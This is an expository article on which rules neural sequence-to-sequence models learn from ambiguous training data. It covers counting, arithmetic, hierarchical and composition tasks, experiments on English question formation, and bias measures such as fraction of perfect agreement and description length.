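# Which rule neural sequence models learn when the training examples fit several

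## One example, many rules

A sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model is a neural network that reads one string of symbols and writes another. Researchers developed the main designs for machine translation, where the training data include millions of sentence pairs. Some experimenters instead train the same designs on a few made-up pairs, or on just one. Many rules fit so little data, and the network's output on new strings gives evidence of which rule it learned.

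Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, introduce the problem with a puzzle. A function f turns 3 into 6. What does it do to 4? The answer is 6 if f returns 6 whatever the input, 7 if f adds 3, and 8 if f doubles. All three rules are simple and all three fit the example. Less obvious rules reach every other answer. Pick any number z and take

f(x) = 6 + (z − 6)(x − 3).

This function gives 6 at x = 3 and z at x = 4. Setting z to 6, 7 or 8 gives the constant rule, the adding rule and the doubling rule, so those three belong to an infinite family that fits the example equally well. A second example would rule out some functions but still leave infinitely many. If f(5) = 10 as well, the constant and adding rules no longer fit, but 2x + c(x − 3)(x − 5) fits for every value of c, and it makes f(4) equal to 8 − c.

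The experiments in this field have the same structure. The experimenter chooses a small training set and at least two rules that fit every example in it, called candidate rules. The experimenter also holds out some inputs, including at least one on which the candidate rules give different answers. After training, the network's outputs on the held-out inputs match either one of the candidates or none of them. Kharitonov and Chaabouni built four synthetic tasks this way. Two of them represent numbers as runs of a repeated symbol, so "3 gives 6" becomes three a's paired with six b's.

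### What the data do not settle

The examples fit the constant, adding and doubling rules, so a learner needs some other basis for choosing between them, usually called inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins, in their survey of how learning systems select their biases, quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances". The term is not a criticism here, since a learner with no bias would have no grounds for any answer to f(4). Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, follow Mitchell in holding that systematic generalisation is impossible without it.

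Wilson and Frank distinguish between bias from a model's inherent properties and bias from its earlier training. A large language model that continues a number pattern has both. The small networks in these experiments start from random weights, so their bias must come from their inherent properties.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni infer a network's bias from its outputs using the poverty of the stimulus, an argument from linguistics for which they cite Noam Chomsky. If a learner generalises in a certain way when nothing in the training data indicates that it should, then its own biases are responsible. They train networks on very few examples, often just one, which makes the premise easy to check. Anyone can see that f(3) = 6 contains no hint in favour of one rule, which nobody could confirm for millions of sentence pairs by inspecting them.

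If two rules give the same answer on every held-out input, outputs that perfectly match one also perfectly match the other, so they cannot show which of the two the model learned. For this reason, Wilson and Frank warn that an experimenter who considers too few rules can overestimate or underestimate a bias.

For another, "the learner" covers everything other than the data: the network's architecture (how its parts connect), its size, the algorithm that adjusts its weights, how long that algorithm runs, and how much noise the experimenter adds during training. The inference supports attributing the choice of rule only to all of these factors together. Attributing it to the architecture in particular requires further experiments that vary one factor and hold the rest fixed.

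### Able to and inclined to

A network's bias is also different from its capability. Kharitonov and Chaabouni contrast their question with theoretical work on which rules a learner can discover at all. They cite Gail Weiss and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that LSTM cells, the recurrent units described below, can count. This means that some setting of the weights makes the network count. It takes experiments to find out whether training on a given example leads to that setting or to one of the many others that fit the example.

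The distinction is easy to overlook when data are abundant. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) argued that if some setting of a large network's weights solves a problem, training will find it, provided the labelled examples contain enough information to specify the weights. One example falls far short of this condition. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the correct output for each training input, and on the puzzle's single example, a network that always writes six b's can score as well as one that doubles.

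### How a seq2seq model writes its answer

All the models in question share a division of labour. An encoder turns the input string into one or more vectors, that is, lists of numbers. A decoder then writes the output one token at a time, a token being a single symbol of the vocabulary, and at each step it takes in the encoder's vectors together with the tokens that it has already written. In symbols, the model breaks the probability of an output y₁, y₂, …, yₘ for an input x into a product:

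p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x).

During training the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens at each step, whatever it would have written itself, a practice called teacher forcing.

The end-of-sequence token closes every string, and the decoder stops when it produces one. Sutskever and colleagues point out that this lets a model assign probabilities to outputs of every possible length. The network therefore also has to learn how long its output should be. A model that answers four a's with eight b's has to give the end-of-sequence token a low probability at each of the first eight steps and a high probability at the ninth.

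At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the experimenter needs a procedure for turning these probabilities into a string. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Translation systems often use beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and returns the highest-scoring complete one. Kharitonov and Chaabouni decoded greedily when they compared outputs with rules, so each trained network in their experiments produces one output for each input.

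Two trained copies of the same network can differ because training starts from random weights. The seed is the number that fixes these weights and every other random choice in a run. In large-scale training, those choices include the order of the examples, but Kharitonov and Chaabouni put all their examples into a single batch, so the seed mainly determines the initial weights and the dropout noise. They trained each learner with 100 seeds. For comparison, Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017) averaged their translation scores over three in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*. An average suits a translation score, but here it would make a learner that doubles in half its runs and repeats a stored answer in the other half look like one that does something in between. A bias here is a tendency across seeds, so a single run is weak evidence of it.

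Dropout is noise that the experimenter adds during training and switches off afterward, so it is part of the training procedure rather than the architecture. At each update it sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. With a dropout probability of 0.5, which Kharitonov and Chaabouni used, each value it applies to has an even chance of being set to zero, and the rest are doubled. Dropout is normally used to stop a network from relying too heavily on particular units and so fitting the training set too closely. When the training set is a single example, it could therefore plausibly influence which rule the network learns.

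### How each architecture takes in a string

The candidate rules in these experiments depend on properties such as a string's length, its fifth symbol, or its middle symbol. A network can follow such a rule only if the decoder receives information about position. The three standard architectures provide this information in different ways.

The oldest of them, the recurrent network, reads the string one symbol at a time and keeps a running state, a vector that it recomputes at every step from the current symbol and the previous state, using the same weights each time. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates, which are learned multipliers that control how much of the old state is kept and how much of the new symbol enters. An LSTM needs no separate signal for position because, as Gehring and colleagues note, recurrent models can learn where they are in a sequence by computing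 the state. The state has been updated three times after three a's and four times after four, so the two states can differ even though every symbol was the same. If the state changes by a fixed amount at each step, it counts the a's.

Without attention, the decoder gets only the encoder's last state. In the design of Sutskever and colleagues, the encoder compresses the whole input into this one fixed-size vector, and the decoder starts from it. The vector must hold everything the decoder uses about the input, including the input's length and middle symbol.

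Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck and so added attention. Their encoder keeps its state hⱼ for every input position j. Before writing token i, the decoder computes a score eᵢⱼ for each position from its current state and hⱼ. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ), and uses the weighted average cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ as its summary of the input for that step. The decoder can therefore draw on different parts of the string at each step. Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested LSTMs with and without attention. Their encoder reads from left to right, so its state at position j carries information only about the symbols up to j. Sutskever and colleagues instead fed the input in reverse, and Bahdanau and colleagues ran one encoder in each direction.

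A convolutional network, or CNN, computes a vector for each position from a window of neighbouring symbols. It has no running state, so it can compute the vectors for all positions at once. Stacking layers increases the number of symbols each vector covers. In the model of Gehring and colleagues, six layers with windows of five symbols cover 25. The CNN in the 2020 experiments has a single layer with a window of three, so each encoder vector covers one symbol and its immediate neighbours. Only the decoder combines information from distant parts of the string, through attention.

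Windows alone would give such a network little information about position. In a string of forty a's, for example, nearly every window contains the same three symbols. Gehring and colleagues therefore add a vector for absolute position to each input symbol's vector, and do the same for the tokens that the decoder has written. The network learns these position vectors during training, along with its other weights. The attention step then averages the encoder's outputs together with the original input vectors, which include the position vectors. The decoder can therefore learn to put its attention weight directly on the symbol in fifth place, whatever surrounds it.

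*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which uses neither recurrence nor convolution. Its encoder applies attention within the input string. Each position yields three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of one position with the keys of all positions, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Several such comparisons, called heads, run in parallel, and the 2020 experiments used eight. A single layer therefore connects any two positions directly, while a recurrent network must carry information through every step in between and a convolutional network needs enough layers for its windows to span the gap. This gives the Transformer the shortest path for a rule that compares the start of a string with its end.

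A weighted average, however, ignores order. If the input symbols are shuffled, each symbol gets the same vector as before without another signal of order. The average does preserve proportion, so with equal weights over aaaab, it is four parts a to one part b, wherever the b stands. *Attention Is All You Need* adds order information through a position vector, which is added to each symbol's vector at the bottom of both encoder and decoder. *Sockeye* (2017), which describes a translation toolkit, gives the lack of recurrent connections as the reason convolutional models also need position vectors.

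The CNN and the Transformer in the 2020 experiments get their position vectors from different sources, which matters when inputs are longer than the training example. The CNN learns its vectors, so a position that never occurs in training keeps its random initial vector. The Transformer computes its vectors from a fixed formula, using sine and cosine waves with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 · 2π positions. The formula defines a vector for every position, including those absent from training, and for any fixed k, the vector k places further along is the same linear function of the current one at every position. Vaswani and colleagues chose the waves partly in the hope that the model would extend to longer sequences than those in training. But the formula guarantees only that the vectors exist, and the weights that use them are still fitted to the positions in the training data.

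## How rule choice was tested before 2020

Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiments drew on two earlier lines of work. Linguists and cognitive scientists had trained seq2seq models on about a hundred thousand English-like sentences and checked which of two grammatical rules the models learned. Kharitonov and Chaabouni cite this work for an earlier way of comparing a network's outputs with candidate rules. Machine-learning researchers had also trained image networks on a single picture, and Kharitonov and Chaabouni credit them with inspiring the decision to train on as little as one example.

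### English questions and the evidence from children

English turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as *can* or *do*, to the front. "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?" A learner who has seen only sentences like this could have learned either of two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so it depends on how the words group into clauses. The rules also agree on "The newt can confuse my yak who will sleep". This sentence has two auxiliaries, but the main clause's auxiliary comes first.

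The hierarchical and linear rules produce different questions when the subject contains a relative clause (a clause that modifies a noun). From "My walrus that will eat can giggle", the hierarchical rule makes "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" and the linear rule makes "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"

Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with a constraint that excludes linear rules, because they rarely hear questions of this kind and yet all learn the hierarchical rule. In support of the first premise, Brian MacWhinney reported in 2004 that he had found only one example in about three million utterances addressed to children, though Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz had earlier disputed the claim that children never hear the critical cases.

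The classic test of the second premise comes from Crain and Nakayama's *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (1987). Thirty children aged three to five asked a Jabba the Hutt doll questions, following prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." Of the 168 questions, 101 were grammatical. Among the 67 errors, 39 had an extra auxiliary ("Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?") and 15 broke off and started again with a pronoun. No child moved the verb out of the relative clause, which is the error the linear rule would produce.

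The test sentences weaken this evidence somewhat. Five of the six contained *is* twice, so when a child's question had an extra *is*, it is unclear which of the two the child had copied to the front. Questions of this kind also stay hard for years. In a 2008 study by Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine, children aged six to seven got only about 65% of them right.

### Recurrent networks on a fragment of English

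Researchers can use neural networks to test whether these premises imply an innate constraint. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) tested whether a network without such a constraint could learn the hierarchical rule from ambiguous sentences. They generated 120,000 training sentences from a small grammar with a 66-word vocabulary. A final token indicated whether the network should repeat the sentence or turn it into a question. Sentences whose subject had a relative clause appeared only in the repetition task, so every question in the training set fit both rules.

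The team tested three recurrent designs, each with and without attention. The simple recurrent network (SRN) has no gates. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has gates and one state vector, and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) has gates and two state vectors. The team trained each of the six combinations with 100 random seeds on each of two versions of the language, 1,200 networks in all.

Five of the six designs got more than 94% of new sentences of the familiar types exactly right. On the withheld questions, even the best design got only about 13% exactly right, because the networks dropped, repeated or confused words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word of the output, using sentences whose two auxiliaries differed. Given "my yak who the seal can amuse will giggle", an output starting with *will* matches the hierarchical rule, and one starting with *can* matches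 the linear rule.

The GRU with attention was the only type of model that strongly favored fronting the main auxiliary. The GRU without attention fronted the first auxiliary nearly every time, as did most LSTMs, with or without attention. However, one LSTM with attention followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly.

The second version of the language replaced *can* and *will* with forms of *do* that agree with their subjects. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high_five your peacocks", the second auxiliary is *do* because it agrees with *walruses*, even though *newt* is closer. This change made all six designs more likely to front the main auxiliary. It complicates the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The questions in the training set were ambiguous, but other features of the same sentences contained clues to hierarchy, so a network's own bias could not alone explain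 its preference for the main auxiliary.

First-word accuracy also overstated how much of the hierarchical rule a network had learned. McCoy and colleagues sorted the outputs of the GRU with attention by which auxiliary the network had fronted and which it had deleted from its original position. Only 3% followed the hierarchical rule by fronting the second auxiliary and deleting it from its original position. Another 21% fronted the second auxiliary and deleted nothing, the most common error among the children Crain and Nakayama studied. A further 24% fronted the second and deleted the first, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim", an error none of those children made. All of these outputs begin with the right word, so a high first-word score shows only that a network fronts the main auxiliary.

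### A second task, and networks built as trees

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) repeated the question test with more network designs and added a task on verb tense. A network might move the main auxiliary to the front for reasons specific to questions, such as which word sequences are frequent, but a general preference for hierarchy should show up in both tasks.

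In the tense task, the network rewrites a past-tense sentence in the present, so "my yak swam" becomes "my yak swims". *Swam* has one form for singular and plural, so the network has to get the verb's number from the other words. The hierarchical rule makes each verb agree with its subject, and the linear rule makes each verb agree with the nearest preceding noun. Both rules give *swims* for "my yak swam". For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule gives *swims* and the linear rule gives *swim*. The training set again contained only sentences on which the two rules agree.

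McCoy and colleagues also separated two kinds of attention. Location-based attention, which the 2018 networks had used, computes its weights using only information from the decoder. Content-based attention also uses the encoder's vectors, as in the design of Bahdanau and colleagues. The table gives the median share, over 100 seeds, of held-out sentences on which each network followed the hierarchical rule, judged by the first word for questions and by the main verb for tense. The table omits the SRN without attention, which failed even on familiar sentence types.

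| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| SRN, location-based attention | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| SRN, content-based attention | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GRU, no attention | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GRU, location-based attention | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| GRU, content-based attention | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, no attention | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| LSTM, location-based attention | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, content-based attention | 0.01 | 0.00 |
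| Ordered Neurons LSTM, no attention | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tree encoder and tree decoder, no attention | 0.99 | 0.94 |

On questions, the SRN scored higher with content-based attention than with location-based attention, while the GRU scored much lower. Scores also varied with the random seed, from 0.17 to 0.90 for the SRN with content-based attention. On tense, however, every network that reads word by word made the verb agree with the nearest noun. A general preference for hierarchy therefore does not explain why the GRU with location-based attention fronted the main auxiliary, and McCoy and colleagues leave the cause open.

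They did find part of the reason why GRUs and LSTMs differ. An LSTM updates its cell state, the second of its two vectors, by

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ,

where the gates fₜ and iₜ lie between 0 and 1 and the new content gₜ lies between −1 and 1. If all three stay close to 1, the state grows by about one with each word and so tracks position, which is what a linear rule needs. The GRU's update is

hₜ = zₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ)h̃ₜ,

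where h̃ₜ is the new content. The two weights sum to one, so the state is always an average of values between −1 and 1 and cannot grow in this way.

To test the idea, the team divided the LSTM's two gates by their sum, which bounds the state, and gave the GRU a separate input gate, which removes the bound. With location-based attention, bounding the LSTM raised its score on questions from 0.05 to 0.43, and removing the GRU's bound lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.54. Each change altered one feature and left the task and training the same, so the results are good evidence that the bound matters. The bound does not explain the whole gap, because the bounded LSTM still scored well below the ordinary GRU. The LSTM's linear preference is also not a fixed property of its design, since LSTMs showed the opposite preference in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiments, possibly because of dropout.

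The last two rows of the table show results for networks designed with hierarchy in mind. The Ordered Neurons LSTM restricts how the parts of its state can change, which should make it form a tree of the sentence by itself, but it followed the linear rule on both tasks. The experimenters give the tree network the correct parse, which groups the words into phrases and clauses. Its encoder merges the vectors of neighbouring units into one vector for the larger unit, and repeats this until one vector represents the whole sentence. Its decoder runs the process in reverse. The tree network was the only one to follow the hierarchical rule on both tasks, and it got 69% of the withheld questions entirely right, while all the others stayed near zero.

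Both the encoder and the decoder had to be tree-based for the model to do well. With a tree encoder and an ordinary decoder, it scored 0.13 on questions. With an ordinary encoder and a tree decoder, it scored 0.90 on questions but got none of the familiar test sentences exactly right.

To check whether a tree network's structure forces it to learn the hierarchical rule, McCoy and colleagues trained one on questions that unambiguously followed the linear rule. It learned them, fronting the linearly first auxiliary every time. An ordinary GRU trained on unambiguously hierarchical questions learned those equally well. Both networks could therefore learn to front either auxiliary, but they differed in which one they fronted when the training data fit both rules.

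The tree network also had the correct parse of each sentence, which the other networks lacked. When the team gave it trees of a uniform shape that ignored the grammar, its scores fell to 0.05 on questions and 0.07 on tense. An ordinary GRU given the correct parse as brackets in the sentences scored 0.35 on questions and 0.00 on tense. So a reliable hierarchical preference needed both the correct parse and a network whose computation followed it. This makes the result less useful as a model of a child, who has to work out the parse without being told. McCoy and colleagues suggest that children might find the parse using innate knowledge or cues such as intonation and meaning.

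Another experiment shows how hard it is to trace a preference to its source in such data. The team trained a GRU on both tasks at once, with hierarchical evidence for questions and ambiguous evidence for tense. Its score on tense rose only from 0.04 to 0.17, but it reached 0.99 when they added auxiliaries to the tense sentences. McCoy and colleagues conclude that this apparent transfer of a hierarchical rule from questions to tense is probably spurious, because the question data also contained sentences such as "my zebras by the yak do read", which show directly that a verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them.

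Even with a grammar of 75 words, researchers had to search the training set for unintended hints. Agreement, recurring phrases and frequent word sequences can all favour one rule. Researchers also could not score whole outputs, because the networks had trouble with individual words. The two studies covered only recurrent and tree-structured networks; researchers began to report question-formation results for Transformers in 2021.

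### One image, two functions

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained a network to reproduce a single image, a 28-by-28-pixel handwritten 7 from the MNIST collection of digits. Two simple functions do this perfectly: the identity function, which returns any image unchanged, and the constant function, which always returns the 7. The constant function corresponds to a seq2seq model that repeats a stored answer.

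After training, the researchers tested the networks on other digits, pictures of clothing, geometric patterns and random noise, and measured how strongly the outputs correlated with those of each candidate function. Which function a network learned depended on its architecture and number of layers, although the researchers had expected every network to learn the constant function.

In a fully connected network, every output pixel has its own weight for every input pixel. With one layer and no other operations, the network multiplies the image by a matrix W, and the result of training can be worked out exactly. Write x̂ for the training image and I for the matrix that leaves every image unchanged. The gradient of the training error is (W − I)x̂x̂ᵀ, so each update changes only how W treats the part of an image that lies along x̂. Training therefore ends with

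f(x) = p + W₀(x − p), where p = (x̂ᵀx / ‖x̂‖²) x̂.

Here p is the part of the new image x that resembles the training image, and W₀ holds the random initial weights. When x is the 7 used in training, p equals x̂ and W₀ has nothing left to act on, so the output is exact. When x has nothing in common with the 7, p is zero and the output is noise, so the network has learned neither of the two candidate functions.

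Deeper fully connected networks shifted to learning the constant function, even when every layer was linear. A stack of linear layers with no narrow layer in the middle can represent essentially the same functions as a single linear layer, so the deeper network's different bias must come from how gradient descent reaches a solution.

Convolutional networks behaved differently. With 5 × 5 filters and up to five layers, they came close to the identity function, apart from flaws at the image borders. At intermediate depths, their outputs matched neither the input nor the 7, and resembled those of an edge detector, keeping only outlines. With 20 layers, they produced the 7 for any input. Yet a 20-layer network trained on 60,000 digits did approximate the identity function, even on images that were not digits, so a network of that depth could still learn it.

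A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, which helps explain why the shallow networks succeeded. Each of the image's 784 positions constrains the filter's weights, so one image amounts to hundreds of examples of copying a pixel. A one-layer network with one 5 × 5 filter has only 25 weights to learn, and Zhang and colleagues prove that training such a layer must produce the identity function if the image's patches are varied enough. Consistent with this account, smaller training images, which contain fewer patches, and very large filters, which have far more weights to learn, both pushed networks toward the constant function.

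The same weight sharing makes the constant function hard for a convolutional network to compute, even though the function is easy to describe in words. A filter that works identically everywhere provides no direct information about where in the image the strokes of the 7 belong. The 20-layer networks still learned the function, by growing the digit inward from the borders, layer by layer. When the researchers changed the input size, the shape of the output changed too.

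Besides depth and filter size, the random initial weights had a large effect on what the networks learned. Five-layer networks with only three channels (parallel filters in each layer) often failed to reproduce the centre of the image, although two channels are enough in principle to represent the identity function. Adding channels to 20-layer networks did not stop them from learning a constant function.

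These image results do not carry over directly to strings. The image networks produced all their pixels at once, at a size set by the input, so they never had to learn when to stop. Counting and doubling, which change the length of the output, have no counterpart in the image task. The convolutional networks also lacked the position vectors and attention that let a seq2seq CNN find the fifth symbol of a string. Zhang and colleagues left recurrent networks and language to future work.

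## The 2020 experiments: four tasks and two measures

Kharitonov and Chaabouni released their study in June 2020 and presented it in 2021 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The tasks have between one and 76 training examples made from a few meaningless symbols, so an experimenter can compare a model's whole output with the output each rule would produce. This had not been practical with English-like sentences.

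### The four tasks

The two arithmetic tasks use one training example each, the hierarchical task uses four, and the composition task uses 46, 64 or 76. In the table, aˡ stands for l copies of the symbol a.

| Task | Training examples | Held-out inputs | Sample input | Each rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise | aˡ → bˡ, with l = 10, 20, 30 or 40 | aᵐ, with m from l − 10 to l + 10 | twelve a's, after training with l = 10 | count: 12 b's; memorise: 10 b's |
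| Add or multiply | aˡ → b²ˡ, with l = 5, 10, 15 or 20 | aᵐ, with m from l − 3 to l + 3 | twelve a's, after training with l = 10 | add: 22 b's; multiply: 24 b's; memorise: 20 b's |
| Hierarchical or linear | aaaabaaaa → b, bbbbabbbb → a, aaaaaaaaa → a, bbbbbbbbb → b | the same patterns with 2 to 6 symbols on each side of the middle | aabaa | hierarchical: b; linear: a |
| Compose or memorise | aᵢ → bᵢ for 40 symbols, and *thrice* aᵢ → bᵢbᵢbᵢ for M of them, with M = 6, 24 or 36 | *thrice* aᵢ for the other 40 − M symbols | *thrice* a₄₀ | compose: b₄₀b₄₀b₄₀; memorise: b₄₀ |

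In the counting task, each network trains on one value of l. The test range always extends ten symbols either way, so it is wider relative to l when l is small. A network trained on ten a's is tested on strings from zero to twice the training length, while one trained on forty is tested on strings of thirty to fifty, all within a quarter of the training length. The same is true of the adding task, where test lengths run from 2 to 8 when l is 5 and from 17 to 23 when l is 20. If a network's preference changes with l, the cause could be the longer training example or the relatively closer test strings.

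The adding task is the puzzle f(3) = 6 written in symbols. If the training input has length l, then for a test input of length m, memorising gives 2l symbols, adding gives l + m and multiplying gives 2m, so the answers are spaced |m − l| symbols apart. With l = 10 and eleven a's, they are 20, 21 and 22. A network that miscounts by one near the training length can therefore give a neighbouring rule's answer, and only test strings with lengths further from l separate the rules clearly. In an appendix, Kharitonov and Chaabouni also tripled the length instead of doubling it, which allows four candidate rules with outputs of 3l, 2l + m, l + 2m and 3m symbols.

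In the hierarchical task, the training strings have the form xᵈyxᵈ, where x and y are each a or b and d is the depth. The hierarchical rule returns the middle symbol, and the linear rule returns the symbol in position d + 1. Kharitonov and Chaabouni set d to 4 in training because their networks could not consistently learn the training examples at greater depths, so the linear rule always returns the fifth symbol. For the depth-6 string aaaaaabaaaaaa, the hierarchical rule returns the seventh symbol, b, and the linear rule returns the fifth, a. The shortest test strings have depth 2 because a string of three symbols has no fifth. Both rules give the same answer for strings made of one repeated symbol, so only two of the four strings at each new depth distinguish them. The nesting is far simpler than that of English clauses, since finding the midpoint is enough to follow the hierarchical rule.

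The composition task is similar to SCAN but smaller. SCAN is a benchmark by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni in which networks translate commands into sequences of actions. In the arithmetic tasks, a network that follows the memorisation rule repeats one stored output whatever the input, whereas in this task it ignores only the word *thrice* and gives the output it learned for the symbol alone. The training data are also less neutral between the two rules than in the other tasks. With M = 36, *thrice* triples the output for 36 of the 40 symbols in training, and a network that follows the memorisation rule has to treat all 36 as exceptions. Both rules fit the data, but 36 examples strongly suggest that *thrice* means tripling, which weakens any argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

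In all four tasks, the input and output vocabularies share no symbols. In the hierarchical task, for example, an a in the output is a different token from an a in the input, so the network has to learn the correspondence from the four examples.

### Models and training

Kharitonov and Chaabouni compared an LSTM without attention, an LSTM with attention, a CNN and a Transformer, using the implementations in fairseq, a software toolkit for sequence models. Each encoder and decoder had one layer. All four models had an embedding size of 16, meaning that each token is represented as a vector of 16 numbers, and a hidden size of 512.

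Setting 512 in all three architectures did not give them equal room to store information, because the number refers to something different in each. It is the length of the LSTM's running state, the number of filters in the CNN, and the width of the Transformer's feed-forward part, a small network applied to each position separately. The vectors that a standard Transformer passes between positions have the embedding size, here 16, and the eight attention heads divide them into pieces of two numbers each.

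Training used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. It ran for 3,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. All the examples fit in one batch, so each epoch updated the weights once. The learning rate, which scales the updates, rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 over the first 1,000 epochs. The dropout probability was 0.5. Each learner had 100 runs with different seeds.

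Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested how much the results depended on these choices by repeating the tasks with 1, 3 and 10 layers, hidden sizes of 128, 512 and 1,024, embedding sizes of 16, 64 and 256, and dropout probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. They used 20 seeds for each check and changed one setting at a time, so they could not detect effects that appear only when two settings change together. They left out any setting in which fewer than 70% of the runs learned the training examples.

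They also tested a variant closer to the GPT language models, which have only a decoder. Such a model could take the counting task as a text to continue. The experimenter trains it to follow "aaa" and a separator with "bbb", then prompts it with "aaaa" and the separator. The network they used for this purpose was the joint source-target self-attention model, which Tianyu He and colleagues had introduced for translation in 2018. It differs from the standard Transformer in three ways:

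- Each decoder layer attends to the encoder layer at the same level, where a standard decoder attends only to the encoder's last layer.
- One attention step covers both the input and the output written so far. A standard decoder has a separate step for each.
- The encoder and decoder share their attention and feed-forward weights.

With these changes, the encoder and decoder are separate mostly in name. The variant resembles a language model more in structure than in training, because it still learned to map given inputs to outputs, as the other networks did. At an embedding size of 16, too few runs learned the training examples of the hierarchical and composition tasks, so the experimenters used 64, with 20 seeds. The variant's preferences were close to those of the standard Transformer.

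### Fraction of perfect agreement

The simpler of the two measures is the fraction of perfect agreement (FPA). For a candidate rule C,

FPA(C) = (number of seeds whose output equals C(x) for every held-out x) / (number of seeds).

A high FPA is strong evidence. After training on forty a's, a run counts toward the counting rule only if it produces exactly the right number of b's for each of twenty new lengths, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The standard error of an FPA is at most 5 percentage points with 100 seeds, but can reach 11 with the 20 seeds used in the additional checks.

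A low value is much harder to interpret because FPA ignores near misses. A network that counts correctly at nineteen lengths and writes one b too few at the twentieth adds nothing to the score, just like a network that writes nonsense. A perfect score is also harder to get when there are more held-out inputs. In the composition task, a run must get four new strings right when M is 36 but thirty-four when M is 6. A network with an independent 90% chance of getting each string right would score perfectly 66% of the time in the first case and 3% in the second. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni applied their method to SCAN itself, which has 7,706 test commands, they dropped FPA because every score would have been zero, and counted correct outputs instead.

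FPA also cannot rank two rules when every run follows a third. If every run on the adding task repeats the stored answer, for example, memorisation scores 1 and adding and multiplying both score 0, even if the networks consistently gave one of those two a higher probability. Greedy decoding hides such differences because it returns the same string whether the network gave each token a probability of 51% or 99%.

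### Description length

The second measure uses the probabilities themselves. It starts from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which treats prediction as the continuation of a string. The puzzle becomes "3 → 6; 4 →", and Solomonoff chooses the continuation for which the shortest programs produce the whole string. Kharitonov and Chaabouni replace the length of a program with the length of a message that encodes the data using a particular learner's probabilities. They hypothesize that a learner is biased toward rule C₁ over rule C₂ if the data extended with C₁'s answers can be encoded in a shorter message than the data extended with C₂'s.

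Calculating this length involves an imagined sender, Alice, who has all the inputs and outputs, and a receiver, Bob, who has only the inputs. Alice wants to send Bob the outputs in as short a message as possible. They agree beforehand on the network, its initial weights, the order of the inputs, the random seeds and the training procedure.

If Alice and the receiver both assign probability p to an output, she can send it in a message of length −log p, a standard result of information theory. Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that rounding adds at most one bit to the whole message. With natural logarithms, the length is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. An output with probability 1 takes 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 takes 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 takes 4.61.

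The transmission then proceeds as follows:

1. Neither party has a trained network yet, so Alice sends the first output y₁ with a code that treats all tokens as equally likely. The cost is c = |y₁| · log |V|, where |y₁| is the number of tokens in the output and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.
2. Alice and Bob each train a copy of the network on the pair (x₁, y₁). They share everything that affects training, so the two copies are identical.
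3. Alice sends y₂ using the probabilities from this network, at a cost of −log p(y₂ | x₂). Bob has the same probabilities and can decode the message.
4. Both train again, now on the first two pairs, and Alice sends y₃. They continue in this way until Bob has all k outputs.

Adding up the costs gives the description length,

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | xₜ) + c,

where the sum runs from t = 2 to k, and the probability at step t comes from the network trained on the first t − 1 pairs. Kharitonov and Chaabouni subtract c from their results, since it is the same for every learner and every rule.

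In an invented example, a network has learned one training example, and two held-out inputs remain. Under the first rule, the network gives the correct answer to the first input a probability of 0.9. After training on that answer too, it gives the second correct answer a probability of 0.99. The description length is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.99 = 0.105 + 0.010, or about 0.12 nats. For the second rule, the experimenter starts again from the same training example but supplies the second rule's answers. The probabilities are now 0.01 and 0.5, so the description length is 4.605 + 0.693, or about 5.30 nats. The first rule's description is 5.18 nats shorter. Equivalently, the network gave the first rule's answers a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, about 178 times the second rule's 0.005.

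The second rule's probability rose from 1% to 50% after a single example of it. FPA is measured only on the network trained on the original data, so it would miss this improvement.

### Why the training data go first and the network starts again

In Alice and Bob's story, the examples can come in any order. But the experiments test how a network generalises from the training data to a rule's answers. If the two were shuffled together, the network might learn the answers first and then predict the training data from them. Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore always send the complete training set as the first block, which adds the same length to the message for both rules. They then send the rule's answers in random order, one at a time, except in the hierarchical task, where they send them in blocks of four.

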